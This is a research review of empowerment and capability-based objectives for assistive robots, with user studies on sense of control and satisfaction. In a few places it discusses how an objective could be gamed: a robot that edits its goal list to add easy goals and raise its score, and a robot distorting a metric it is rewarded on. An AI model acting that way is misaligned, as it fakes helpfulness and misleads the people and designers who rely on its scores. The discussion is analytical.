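Reddy and colleagues also checked their score against recordings from earlier studies, covering over 540,000 time steps of people typing by eye gaze, controlling a simulated arm and playing Lunar Lander. In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, the score was higher for players who did worse. The copilot in that study prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment. But a player who hasn't crashed can still influence the rest of the flight. When the researchers measured influence over the state at the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps later, the score correlated positively with performance.

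With the longer horizon for Lunar Lander and one of the arm tasks, the score predicted performance in four of the five sets of recordings, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 across all five. In every set, the interface with the highest average score also had the best average performance. These results are encouraging, but most sets compared only two interfaces. The researchers also discovered that the horizon was wrong by checking how well players had done, which a designer who doesn't know the user's goal can't do. Reddy and colleagues call this the main limit on how generally the method applies.

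### A coding assistant

The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* stops each suggestion where the next piece of text becomes hard to predict. The reasoning is that a programmer's effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will type next, so they have little influence to lose when the assistant writes predictable text. The training only approximates this upper limit, using the probability a language model assigns to text written by a language model simulating a programmer. In a double-blind study, 18 programmers each tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more (p = 0.015). The participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. They were not significantly more likely to rank its suggestions as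 more relevant. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and they were roughly half as long, so people may have liked it because it interrupted them less. The study didn't measure anyone's influence over the finished program, and it is unclear whether a simple rule to suggest less often would have pleased them as much.

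## Ability to attain goals as distinct from influence

Both ordinary and effective empowerment rise when a person's actions have more effect on the future, whether or not she wants those effects. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an alternative in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The robot takes a list of goals the person might have, calculates how likely she would be to attain each one if she pursued it, and combines these probabilities into a single score.

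### Capability and individual power

A person's *capability* to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1. The average assumes that she pursues $g$ while the robot follows its usual policy, which doesn't depend on $g$.

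To calculate capability, you work backward from the goal. Suppose the goal is to drink the tea, and $\gamma_h = 0.9$. Once the mug is in the gripper, one more step brings it to her lips, so her capability there is 0.9. One step earlier, the gripper has a 90% chance of picking up the mug and a 10% chance of knocking it over, which ends the attempt. Her capability there is $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0) \approx 0.73$, which is her 90% chance of success, discounted for two steps of delay.

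The robot does this calculation even if she wants soup today, because capability depends on what would happen if she wanted tea. It therefore needs a model of how she would try to get tea, including the mistakes she would make. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* extends the definition to goals about a whole course of events by discounting from the first moment when the goal is guaranteed. For example, if she wants her bowl to stay where it is for the next hour, that moment is the end of the hour.

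*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If she can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain and none of the others, her individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits, whatever the exponent $\zeta$. For example, if a kitchen machine has one button for tea and one for soup, and both always work, she has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. The exponent matters when success is uncertain. Suppose instead that the first button gives her tea or coffee at random and the second gives her soup or porridge at random. She can then attain four goals, each with a probability of one half. With $\zeta = 1$, the sum is $4 \times \frac{1}{2} = 2$ and she still has 1 bit. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum is $4 \times \frac{1}{4} = 1$ and she has 0 bits.

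| What the machine does | Power, exponent 1 | Power, exponent 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button gives one certain item | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each button gives one of two items at random | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always gives tea, whatever she presses | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gives one of the four at random, whatever she presses | 0 bits | −2 bits | 0 bits |

These examples leave out goals she has already attained. The full proposal requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so the present state always adds at least 1 to the sum and individual power can't be negative.

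Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2 partly because of a symmetry. With four possible outcomes, individual power is 2 bits if a person controls which one occurs, 0 if the outcome is fixed, and −2 if it is left to chance. This choice also makes the formula connecting individual power to empowerment particularly simple. These are reasons of mathematical elegance, not evidence of how many unreliable options a wheelchair user would trade for a reliable one. An exponent of 2 makes one certain goal worth four goals at 50%, or a hundred at 10%.

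### What the axioms require

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from axioms. Their axioms for capability make it depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. Capability is 0 exactly when the human cannot attain the goal and 1 exactly when she has attained it, and its current value depends only on its possible values one step later. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and the discounted probability is the easiest to use.

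The axioms for individual power determine everything except the exponent:

- It doesn't matter which goal is which, only how attainable the goals are.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state scores higher, and an unattainable goal adds nothing. These two requirements lead to a sum over goals.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score. This forces the exponent above 1.
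- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change how states rank, so each capability has to enter as a power.
- When two activities have nothing to do with each other, their scores add up, which requires the logarithm.

*A Fair Objective* motivates the third axiom with a preference for two certain outcomes over two coin tosses. The axiom sounds reasonable in that case, but it also covers much less attractive ones. Suppose the woman can get tea 70% of the time she wants it and can get to the toilet in time 50% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the sum is $0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74$. If the robot changes this to 90% for tea and 30% for the toilet, the sum rises to 0.90. By the first axiom, the robot would get the same score for 30% tea and 90% toilet, although most people would strongly prefer one of these outcomes to the other.

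So far, the only robot trained on this kind of objective is a simulated one on a small grid. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, placed a locked door between a simulated person and her goal. The robot didn't know the goal, and its list of possible goals contained every open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of her way. This is a useful check that a robot can learn from the objective, but the paper didn't compare the objective with empowerment. Unlocking the door also lets the person reach more squares, so a robot that maximised empowerment would probably have learned to do the same.

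### The debt to Sen, and the trouble with counting

The proposal borrows its central idea from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) explain in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* that this approach evaluates people's lives by what they are really able to do and be, instead of by the resources they have. For someone who uses a power wheelchair, the chair is a resource, but the capability to get to the kitchen also depends on whether they can get through the doors.

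The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* points out that anyone who applies the approach has to decide which capabilities matter and how to combine them. Individual power provides a formula for combining them but leaves the choice of goals to the designer.

Economists have found problems with scores like this. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Pattanaik and Xu showed that three plausible axioms leave only one way to rank people's freedom of choice, which is to count their options. According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), they also noticed the weakness in this method. Someone ranks as freer after gaining a new option even if it hardly differs from one she already has.

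Fayard and colleagues give the example of a person with ten ways of walking to work and another who can either walk or cycle. The second person arguably has more choice, despite having fewer options. Individual power has the same problem, because it depends only on the number of attainable goals when each goal is either certain or impossible. If each way of getting to work is a separate goal, the first person has 3.32 bits and the second has 1. If the only goal is to be at work, both have 0. Fayard and colleagues also object that a few good options can be worth more than many poor ones, and individual power doesn't account for the value of a goal.

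### From attainment to influence

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove in *Goal Revelation* (November 2026) that individual power and empowerment are related through *goal revelation*, their term for the mutual information $I(G;\xi)$ between the person's goal $G$ and everything that happens afterwards, $\xi$. It measures how much an observer would learn about her goal by watching what happens. If she is equally likely to have any of four goals and events always make clear which one it was, goal revelation is 2 bits. It is lower if she would do the same thing for two of the goals.

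The result is a chain of inequalities:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is closed-loop empowerment, the maximum information from a person's actions to events over all possible behaviours, measured over whole paths. $I(A \to \xi)$ is the same information for the person's actual behaviour, so it can't exceed $\mathcal{E}$. Goal revelation can't exceed $I(A \to \xi)$, because the person's goal affects the world only through her actions.

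$B$ is a lower bound that depends on individual power. Suppose an observer watches what happens and guesses that the woman wanted whichever goal she attained. If she usually attains her goal, the guess is usually right, so events must reveal a lot about her goal. Fano's inequality uses the guess's error rate to limit how much uncertainty the observer can have left, measured in bits. With two goals, each attainable 90% of the time, and an exponent of 1, the guess is wrong at most 10% of the time. The observer then has at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty left out of 1, so $B$ is 0.53 bits.

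This part of the proof assumes that all goals are equally likely beforehand, that no course of events can satisfy two of them, and that the human has not attained one at the start. The guaranteed minimum on empowerment rises with individual power, and when she can attain every goal without fail or delay, it equals the most that events could reveal about her goal. A robot that raises her individual power therefore raises this minimum, but raising her empowerment guarantees nothing about whether she can attain her goals.

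### Seven light switches

In the first counterexample, empowerment is high but no goals are attainable. In one version, a woman is in a hallway with four doors and seven light switches. She has three steps to reach her goal, which is to be in one of the four rooms. The robot can either keep the doors locked and let the switches work, or unlock the doors and disable the switches.

With working switches, she has eight options at each step, since she can flip one of the seven or do nothing. Over three steps this gives $8^3 = 512$ sequences of events, so her empowerment is 9 bits. With working doors, she can enter any of the four rooms at step one, two or three and stay there, or never enter one, which gives only 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave her stuck in the hallway, unable to attain any of her goals. Her individual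 power is 2 bits with working doors but minus infinity with working switches, because the sum is then zero.

The result also holds when only the final state counts, as in Klyubin and colleagues' original definition. The switches then give 64 possible arrangements, or 6 bits, compared with five final positions, or 2.32 bits, for the doors. When whole paths count, the gap grows without limit as she gets more switches or more time.

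A joystick can control only a couple of things at a time, so an assistive robot that decides what the joystick controls faces much the same choice as a robot that must choose between doors and light switches.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say this counterexample also applies to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which uses effective empowerment, but that seems too strong. A woman who only wants to get into a room will keep trying the doors and ignore the switches. While the doors don't work, her actual behaviour has no effect, so her effective empowerment is 0. With working doors it is 2 bits, so a robot maximising it would choose the doors. The robot could still go wrong if she gave up on the doors and started playing with the switches, because that could raise her effective empowerment to as much as 9 bits.

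### A swapped interface

The second counterexample applies to goal revelation and both kinds of empowerment. Suppose a person wants either tea or soup, with equal probability. An interface gives her what she asked for 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. An observer learns her goal in 90% of cases and learns nothing in the rest, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose someone now swaps the two wires. When she asks for tea she gets soup 90% of the time, and vice versa. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what she wanted, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits, but her chance of getting what she wants falls from 90% to 0. The shuffled keyboard in Reddy and colleagues' work has the same problem. Capability detects the swap without Reddy and colleagues' assumption that confused people give less consistent commands.

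It does need a different assumption, though, which is that she keeps pressing the tea button when she wants tea. If the robot's model allowed her to learn, she would soon press the other button, and her capability would return to 90%. A robot that modelled her as perfectly informed and rational would give both interfaces the same score. That might be fair for two buttons, but it would be badly wrong for a shuffled keyboard, which she might take weeks to learn. So counting goals protects her from a confusing interface only if the robot also has a realistic model of how she copes with one.

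### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random simulated environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a perfectly rational person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was a goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they had to. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the guaranteed minimum 0.274.

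The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the most goal revelation also had the highest guaranteed minimum in 41.8%. Picking a state at random would match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is fairly good, although the paper compares it to a coin flip. The near misses were also close, since the state with the highest minimum was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

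The comparison between empowerment and the minimum, which stands in for individual power, matters more to a designer. Their rankings of the states had a moderate average correlation of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, even though the test favoured agreement by including no useless light switches or swapped wires. Agreement among the measures also tended to fall as the number of actions and outcomes increased. The simulations involved one-step choices and no robot, so they can't be used to estimate how often a real assistant would go wrong.

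According to the paper, Anthropic's Claude did the derivations and wrote the code under an author's direction. But most of the argument depends on the two counterexamples, which you can check by hand.

Another result gives a minimum for goal revelation that could serve as an evaluation metric. It is calculated from how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many listed goals they attain on average, intended or not. With four equally likely goals, a 90% success rate and an average of one goal attained, the minimum is 1.37 bits out of 2. The calculation requires a record of what each person was trying to do, which is often the hard part. The minimum can also be positive when people always attain the wrong goal, so evaluators also need to check the success rate. The paper recommends the metric for monitoring and not for training, since a robot rewarded for the measurement would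 have an incentive to distort it.

### Who chooses the goals

*Goal Revelation* doesn't claim that any of its three measures is a safe objective by itself. Individual power avoids favoring the light switches only because the list of goals contained four rooms and no lighting arrangements. If every arrangement of the switches were also a goal, the switches would again score highest.

*A Fair Objective* notes that the list of goals can distort the score, because a designer may split some goals into many variations or define others very broadly. Suppose the robot can open either the kitchen door or the bathroom door. If the designer lists tea with no sugar, one sugar, two sugars and three sugars as separate goals, and the toilet as one goal, the kitchen door is worth 2 bits and the bathroom door 0. If "tea" is a single goal, the two doors are worth the same.

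To avoid this, the paper suggests treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody can manipulate the list of goals separately from the model of the world. But then the light switches again give her more power than the doors. If she can reliably produce any arrangement she aims for, and we ignore delay, her individual power is 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors, the same as under Klyubin and colleagues' definition. The measure also still depends on the designer's judgement about what matters, because the designer decides which states the model treats as different.

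Heitzig and Potham hope that designers can extract a list of possible goals from large language models, which contain a lot of general information about what people want. This would avoid collecting data about one person's private goals. It is less promising for people whose lives are unusual, and assistive robots are mostly for people whose needs designers tend to overlook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes another kind of list, the central capabilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum derives from human dignity and wants national constitutions to guarantee to everyone up to a threshold. A list like that would cover being able to use the toilet, but it is too general to tell a robot where to put a mug. The user is the most natural person to edit the list, but she would then have to think of her possible goals in advance.

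The robot shouldn't be able to edit the list of goals, because it could then raise its score by adding easy ones, without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave this problem, and a proposed fix, to a separate manuscript. Heitzig and Potham warn of a related kind of wishful thinking, in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate goal list or model of the person.

### Weighting goals by how likely they are

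Individual power treats a goal she has every morning and one she will probably never have as equally important. *A Fair Objective* suggests a possible extension in which the robot weights each goal by its current estimate of how likely she is to have it:

$$\sum_g b(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

With an exponent of 1, this is the success objective from goal inference, discounted for delay. If the robot becomes certain of one goal, it helps with that one. By changing how quickly it updates $b(g)$, a designer can make the robot ignore the human's actual goal, try to infer it, or do something in between.

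But likelihood is a poor measure of importance. Suppose she wants tea 90% of the time and needs the fire exit 1% of the time, and the exponent is 2. The robot can either raise her chance of getting tea from 90% to 100% or unblock the exit, which raises her chance of getting out from 0% to 100%. With equal weights, unblocking the exit adds 1 to the sum and improving the tea adds only 0.19. With weights based on likelihood, improving the tea adds 0.17 and unblocking the exit adds 0.01. Weighting by likelihood would solve the light-switch problem, since she rarely wants a particular lighting arrangement, but it would also leave the exit blocked. To avoid this, the robot would need to know how much each goal matters to her, which is close to the information it was supposed to do without.

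### How this differs from goal inference

To infer a person's goal from her behaviour, a robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each one. To calculate her individual power, the robot uses the same list and model to estimate her chance of achieving each goal. This doesn't require deciding which goal she has, so it doesn't matter if she changes her mind.

A goal-inference robot whose list of possible goals omits the right one may confidently help with a wrong goal. A robot maximising individual power gives a missing goal no weight, but it may still make that goal attainable by accident, for instance by opening a door that leads to something on the list. However, it may give no help at all if its model overestimates the person's abilities. If it assumes that she can steer through a narrow doorway when she can't, it counts the kitchen as already attainable and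 has no reason to widen the doorway.

A robot can bring a person tea without estimating her goal. It can commit in advance to bringing tea whenever she presses a button marked "tea", which increases her ability to get tea. Her button press becomes part of the state, so the robot can respond to it. If there were only three buttons, the robot would choose the three behaviours that together best covered her possible goals.

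Under this formula, a robot that carries someone down a blocked hallway on request gives her the same individual power as a clear hallway, if it is equally fast and reliable. To discourage dependence on the robot, Heitzig and Potham suggest including a chance of breakdown in its world model. Suppose there are ten rooms beyond the boxes and a 10% chance that the robot will have broken down when she needs it. With an exponent of 2 and no discount for delay, being carried on request gives her $\log_2(10 \times 0.81) = 3.02$ bits, while a clear hallway gives her 3.32. The robot would then slightly prefer to move the boxes, but this preference would disappear if its designer assumed that it never breaks down.

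## Satisfaction, sense of control and workload

A person may strongly prefer that a robot clear a hallway rather than carry her down it, or the reverse, even if her individual power score is the same either way. Researchers usually learn such preferences by asking, and they use several kinds of questions.

### What the questionnaires ask

| Measure | Typical question | When researchers ask |
|---|---|---|
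| Satisfaction | Would you like to use this system? | After the person has used it |
| Preference | Which system do you prefer? | After the person has tried all of them |
| Perceived control | Did you feel in control? | After a set of trials |
| Sense of agency | Did you feel that you caused the movement you saw? | Straight after the movement |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | How mentally demanding was the task? | Straight after the task |
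| Satisfaction with a device (QUEST) | How satisfied are you with its comfort, safety and repairs? | After the person has lived with it |

Satisfaction and preference are easy to confuse. A woman might rate two wheelchairs 6 out of 7 each and still pick the same one every time, so separate ratings can miss a difference that matters to her choice. She might also prefer one of two wheelchairs that she considers terrible, so a preference doesn't show that either one is good.

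Perceived control is usually measured with a single questionnaire item, such as "I felt in control". Sense of agency, a concept from cognitive science, is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, distinguish people's judgement that they caused something, which a questionnaire can capture, from the more immediate feeling of having caused it. To measure the feeling, psychologists ask people to press a control, wait for something to move, and estimate the delay. People tend to estimate a shorter delay when they caused the movement. According to one leading theory, the comparator model, people compare what they expected their action to do with what happened, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency.

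The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they did. The Quebec User Evaluation of Satisfaction with assistive Technology (QUEST) is for people who already have a device, so it makes little sense for a prototype that someone has used for twenty minutes. Its current version has twelve items, eight about the device and four about services such as repairs, so a good wheelchair can get a lower score because of poor repair service.

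Suppose a robot arm brings a woman her tea while she holds a joystick that does nothing. Her workload is close to zero and she may be quite satisfied, but she has no reason to feel in control. If she steers the arm herself for three tiring minutes, her workload is high and she probably feels much more in control. We can't tell from either result which she would choose next time.

### Two joystick experiments with different answers

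In two experiments, Javdani and colleagues compared blending, which helps only once the robot is confident of the goal, with their stronger form of assistance, which helps from the start.

In the first study, ten people with experience in robotics used an arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the stronger assistance, pushed the joysticks less, and recognised that they were faster. But they felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007) and tended to prefer it. Their average preference was 2.9 (standard deviation 1.76) on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the stronger assistance. The 95% confidence interval was about 1.6 to 4.2, which just includes the neutral value of 4. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 and the stronger assistance 4.1, which wasn't a significant difference either.

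The experiment shows that faster help can leave people feeling less in control, but it only suggests that they preferred the slower help. Javdani and colleagues were still surprised, because earlier studies had found that people mostly liked whatever got the task done sooner. One participant said the stronger assistance made things a little faster with practice, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants rated the two systems more similarly on whether the robot did what they wanted. Some apparently thought the arm was doing the right thing, but not because of their input.

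The analysis of the second experiment, the feeding task, included 22 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59, who each made five attempts with each of four methods. Their sense of control fell significantly at each step from a plain joystick to blending, to the stronger assistance, to full autonomy. With the stronger assistance they again gave up some control for speed, but this time they liked it more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006).

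The most likely reason is that the task was harder and blending didn't help with its slowest part, turning the fork. One participant complained that with blending, "most of the hard work was done by me." But the results for full autonomy don't support the conclusion that people want as much help as possible with hard tasks. Full autonomy was the fastest method, yet on average people ranked it below the plain joystick, though the difference was not significant. One participant said it made them feel inadequate. Participants also didn't rate it as significantly quicker than the joystick, although it was much quicker, so ratings of speed can't replace measured times.

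Javdani and colleagues report p-values for the feeding questionnaire rather than average ratings, so it is hard to tell how large these differences were.

### People who need the robot

Weak evidence suggests that people with spinal cord injuries have a weaker preference for robot autonomy than able-bodied volunteers do. You might expect the opposite, because the effort of steering is a large part of the problem for them, while able-bodied volunteers can enjoy using a joystick.

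Kim and colleagues compared manual control with full autonomy for people with spinal cord injuries, who used an assistive arm over three weeks. Autonomy reduced their effort, but according to Collier and colleagues, average satisfaction at the end was higher for manual control. The gap was probably small, since Kronhardt and colleagues describe satisfaction as about equal. Javdani and colleagues report that the two methods took about the same time, so people who preferred manual control weren't giving up speed for it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that reducing effort doesn't guarantee satisfaction than it is that people will sacrifice performance to stay in control.

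In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked people with mobility impairments about robot-assisted feeding. As Collier and colleagues summarise it, participants tended to prefer the modes that took more effort but gave them more control.

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that performed well and that people liked using. The robot, a two-armed machine on wheels called the PR2, uses a camera to find food in a bowl, scoops it up, locates the person's mouth and puts the spoon inside. Nine people with motor impairments and ten able-bodied people used it to eat. Both groups reported high success rates and generally described the system as comfortable, safe and easy to use.

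The person using this robot clicks one button to scoop, another to wipe excess food off the spoon and a third to bring it to their mouth, moving the pointer with a finger or a head tracker. They don't steer the spoon. This may be the kind of control that matters when eating, since most people care when the next spoonful arrives and few care what path it takes. The autonomous robot in Javdani and colleagues' feeding task took away the choice between different bites, but with a bowl of yogurt it matters much less where the spoon goes in.

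The study by Park and colleagues can't show that people would choose this robot over a joystick, because it evaluated only one system. Some participants were also not typical users. The nine people with impairments included a long-standing collaborator of the research group, and the ten able-bodied people included the paper's first author.

### A dial for the amount of help

Collier and colleagues measured sense of agency at five levels of assistance. Twenty-four people recruited through a university used a joystick to guide a Kinova arm to a can of tomato paste. The computer blended each person's direction with its own, and its share $\alpha$ was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The joystick always set the speed, so even at $\alpha = 1$ the arm moved only while the person was pushing the joystick.

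After trying each setting of $\alpha$, people answered four questions, such as whether the arm had moved as if it was obeying their will. Scores on all four fell as $\alpha$ rose, mostly in the middle of the range. People could usually tell two settings apart if they differed by at least 0.2.

More help also made the arm's path shorter. Across all the trials, sense of agency and path length had a correlation of 0.52, which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. This system probably does have that trade-off, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Raising $\alpha$ shortens the path and lowers the sense of agency, so the two would be correlated across trials even if they were unrelated at any given setting. The test also treats five ratings from one person as if they came from five people.

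The same people then got a dial to set $\alpha$ themselves, and could turn it at any time while grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. Collier and colleagues told them that time didn't matter. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5, which was also where the dial started. In two thirds of the trials, nobody turned it after the start. Adjusting a dial while steering an arm is extra work, so many people may have put up with the setting they had rather than chosen a compromise.

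People chose settings around full assistance in about 20% of trials and no assistance in about 5%, even though they felt the least agency with full assistance and the most with none. They weren't giving up much, because the computer always headed for the right object and they could stop the arm by letting go. Still, a designer who set the dial to 0 to maximize people's sense of agency would have chosen the wrong setting for most trials.

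Performance would also have been a poor guide to people's preferences. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gopinath and colleagues, in which people customised how a robot shared control with them. The participants chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

### Who decided what the robot would do

A robot can be more autonomous without giving the person less control if the person has told it what to do in advance. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 about four imagined versions of the same household robot: one that was fully autonomous, one that acted autonomously after learning from the user's demonstrations, one that a professional operated remotely, and one that the user operated. Participants rated their expected sense of agency on six five-point questions.

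A statistical model fitted to the answers predicts these averages for someone who hasn't said that they trust the outside operator:

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The user operates it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts autonomously | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it and it acts autonomously | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it remotely | 1.4 |

People's sense of agency depended more on who made the decisions than on whether the robot acted autonomously. A robot controlled by a human professional scored no better than a fully autonomous one, unless the person trusted the professional, in which case the predicted score rises to 2.6. Yang and colleagues say that a robot taught by its user "highly preserved" people's sense of agency, which overstates a score below the middle of the scale. But it clearly scored better than an equally autonomous robot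 programmed by its manufacturer.

Participants also ranked the four robots for different chores. For watering plants and fetching the mail while they were away, they mostly preferred the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching their own medication after surgery, most wanted to operate the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Preferences for feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother fell in between. Many participants wanted a human in charge of these tasks, even if it was someone else, and one compared the remote operator to a pet sitter.

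The participants were giving opinions about robots they had never used. Some worried that they might not operate the robot well, and people who can produce only a few slow commands would have more reason to worry. Someone recovering from surgery might want full control over how the robot fetches her pills but be unable to steer it. A single satisfaction rating for a household robot could also mislead, because the same person may want the robot to make every decision about the plants but none about the pills.

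### Slower, less successful and rated quicker

Song and colleagues found an unusually clear difference between what people did and what they reported when using Assistron, the system in which a pretrained model does the reaching and the user guides the final movements. Seventeen able-bodied novices rearranged a table with Assistron, with a plain joystick and with spoken commands alone. They took 324.5 seconds on average and completed 91.3% of the subtasks with Assistron, compared with 305.9 seconds and 96.3% with the joystick.

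Even so, participants rated Assistron significantly better than the joystick on speed, ease of use, workload and willingness to use it again. They rated it significantly worse on trust and on whether the robot did what they wanted. Whether they were more satisfied with Assistron therefore depends on which questions you count.

People may have thought Assistron was quicker because they were busy for less of the time. It moved without any input for 43.5% of the session, and they used the joystick for only 41.7%, or about 135 seconds. That is less than half as long as they would have steered in the joystick session if they had steered throughout. For people who are tired or in pain, steering less may well matter more than the extra 19 seconds of waiting.

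Song and colleagues also found that people who were slow with the joystick saved more time with Assistron (r = 0.762). Part of this correlation is probably a statistical artefact, because anyone who happened to have a bad run with the joystick would seem to benefit from Assistron even if they had only returned to their normal speed. If the rest of the effect is real, it would be good news for users with impairments.

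Of the three methods, spoken commands alone took the least physical effort but caused the most frustration, because the robot completed only 13.7% of the subtasks. Researchers often average the NASA-TLX scales into one workload score, but here that would hide both results because they would partly cancel out.

### Showing people what the robot has guessed

When users dislike assistance, it may be partly because they don't know which goal the robot has inferred. Chen and colleagues let users feel the robot's guess through the arm's resistance. Two other recent studies tried spoken or on-screen feedback and a change in the arm's route.

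In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) kept the assistance the same and varied only the information users received. Twenty-five people put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling with a Kinova arm. In some trials, a screen drew a box around the object the robot predicted they wanted. In others, the screen showed every candidate object with a confidence score, or a voice gave similar information.

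With any of these, the robot's guess was right significantly more of the time and changed less often. The guessing method hadn't changed, so people must have steered differently once they knew the robot's guess. Belsare and colleagues counted changes in the guess, though they describe the result as fewer corrective inputs. People may also have made fewer corrections with the joystick, but the count doesn't measure those directly.

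Trust improved less reliably. Across four kinds of feedback and two tasks, it rose significantly in one case, when the screen showed a single box during the sorting task. The average rating there rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Still, 88% of people in each task preferred some form of feedback to none. The screen with every candidate and its score was the choice of 52% for the simple shelving task but only 16% for the cluttered sorting task, where 48% chose the single box.

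In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the robot use its route to show which target it had inferred. When two objects are close together, the shortest paths to them look almost the same, so the robot bent its path to make the target obvious. In a simulation with two targets, 20 participants stopped halfway and said which one the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time when it took the direct route, hardly better than chance, and 96% of the time when it bent its path.

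In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, the clearer route raised ratings of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, and ratings of how well the person and robot worked together from 5.3 to 8.2. Joystick input fell by 27%. The arm took over whenever people let go of the joystick, so they could stop steering once they saw that it had identified their goal. But the clearer route took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), so a robot rewarded only for speed would never choose it.

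In the simulation, the most exaggerated version got the highest ratings for being intuitive, but it did no better than a moderate version on collaboration, and some people found it too assertive. Liu and colleagues didn't directly test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Exaggeration might help people notice the mistake sooner, or it might leave them struggling against a robot that is heading more strongly for the wrong object.

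### Why people sometimes prefer help that performs worse

The simplest explanation is that people value control for its own sake. Yang and colleagues cite research linking a greater sense of control to better health and wellbeing in older adults, and people who depend on others for most things presumably value deciding a few for themselves. The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit this explanation well. But people also trade control for other things. In the feeding task, they liked the stronger assistance even though they felt less in control, and they set Collier and colleagues' dial to full assistance more often than to none. A reasonable reading is that control is one of several things people want, and that they give some of it up when the task is hard, the stakes are low and the robot is doing what they would have done.

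The last of these conditions probably explains a good part of the grasping result. Participants said they had to compensate for the stronger assistance and that it made movements they didn't expect. Some who preferred blending had spent much of their time pushing against the robot, which seemed to be following a different route from theirs. They may have disliked losing control or just disliked that route, and the questionnaire can't separate the two. Participants might answer differently if the robot learned each person's preferred route.

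Errors also affect satisfaction, and people judge them differently depending on how the robot is controlled. In the feeding study, eight people failed to get a bite in at least one fully autonomous trial, and five of them blamed the algorithm in their comments. Nineteen had failures with the plain joystick, but only two commented on their own performance, while others said that the system "seemed off". People didn't blame the algorithm for failures with the two shared methods. These were voluntary comments from a small group, so the proportions don't mean much. But if the pattern holds, a fully autonomous robot has to make considerably fewer mistakes than its user to be equally welcome.

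It is hard to judge how much of users' dislike of assistance is due to novelty. One participant in the grasping study disliked the stronger assistance at first but then began to prefer it slightly, which suggests that users may underrate unfamiliar help in a ten-minute trial. The best evidence on this is the three-week study by Kim and colleagues, in which satisfaction with manual control was no lower at the end. But people also get better at steering with practice, so a longer trial can favour manual control as well as autonomy.

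Most of these experiments used able-bodied and often young participants, and Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently. This limitation is serious, but it doesn't account for the preference for control, because the two studies of people with impairments tended to find it too. It should make designers more cautious about the size of the effect, since a participant who can eat with their own hands at home has little reason to care about ten extra mode switches, while someone who faces them at every meal might care a lot about avoiding them.

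### Feeling in control and having influence

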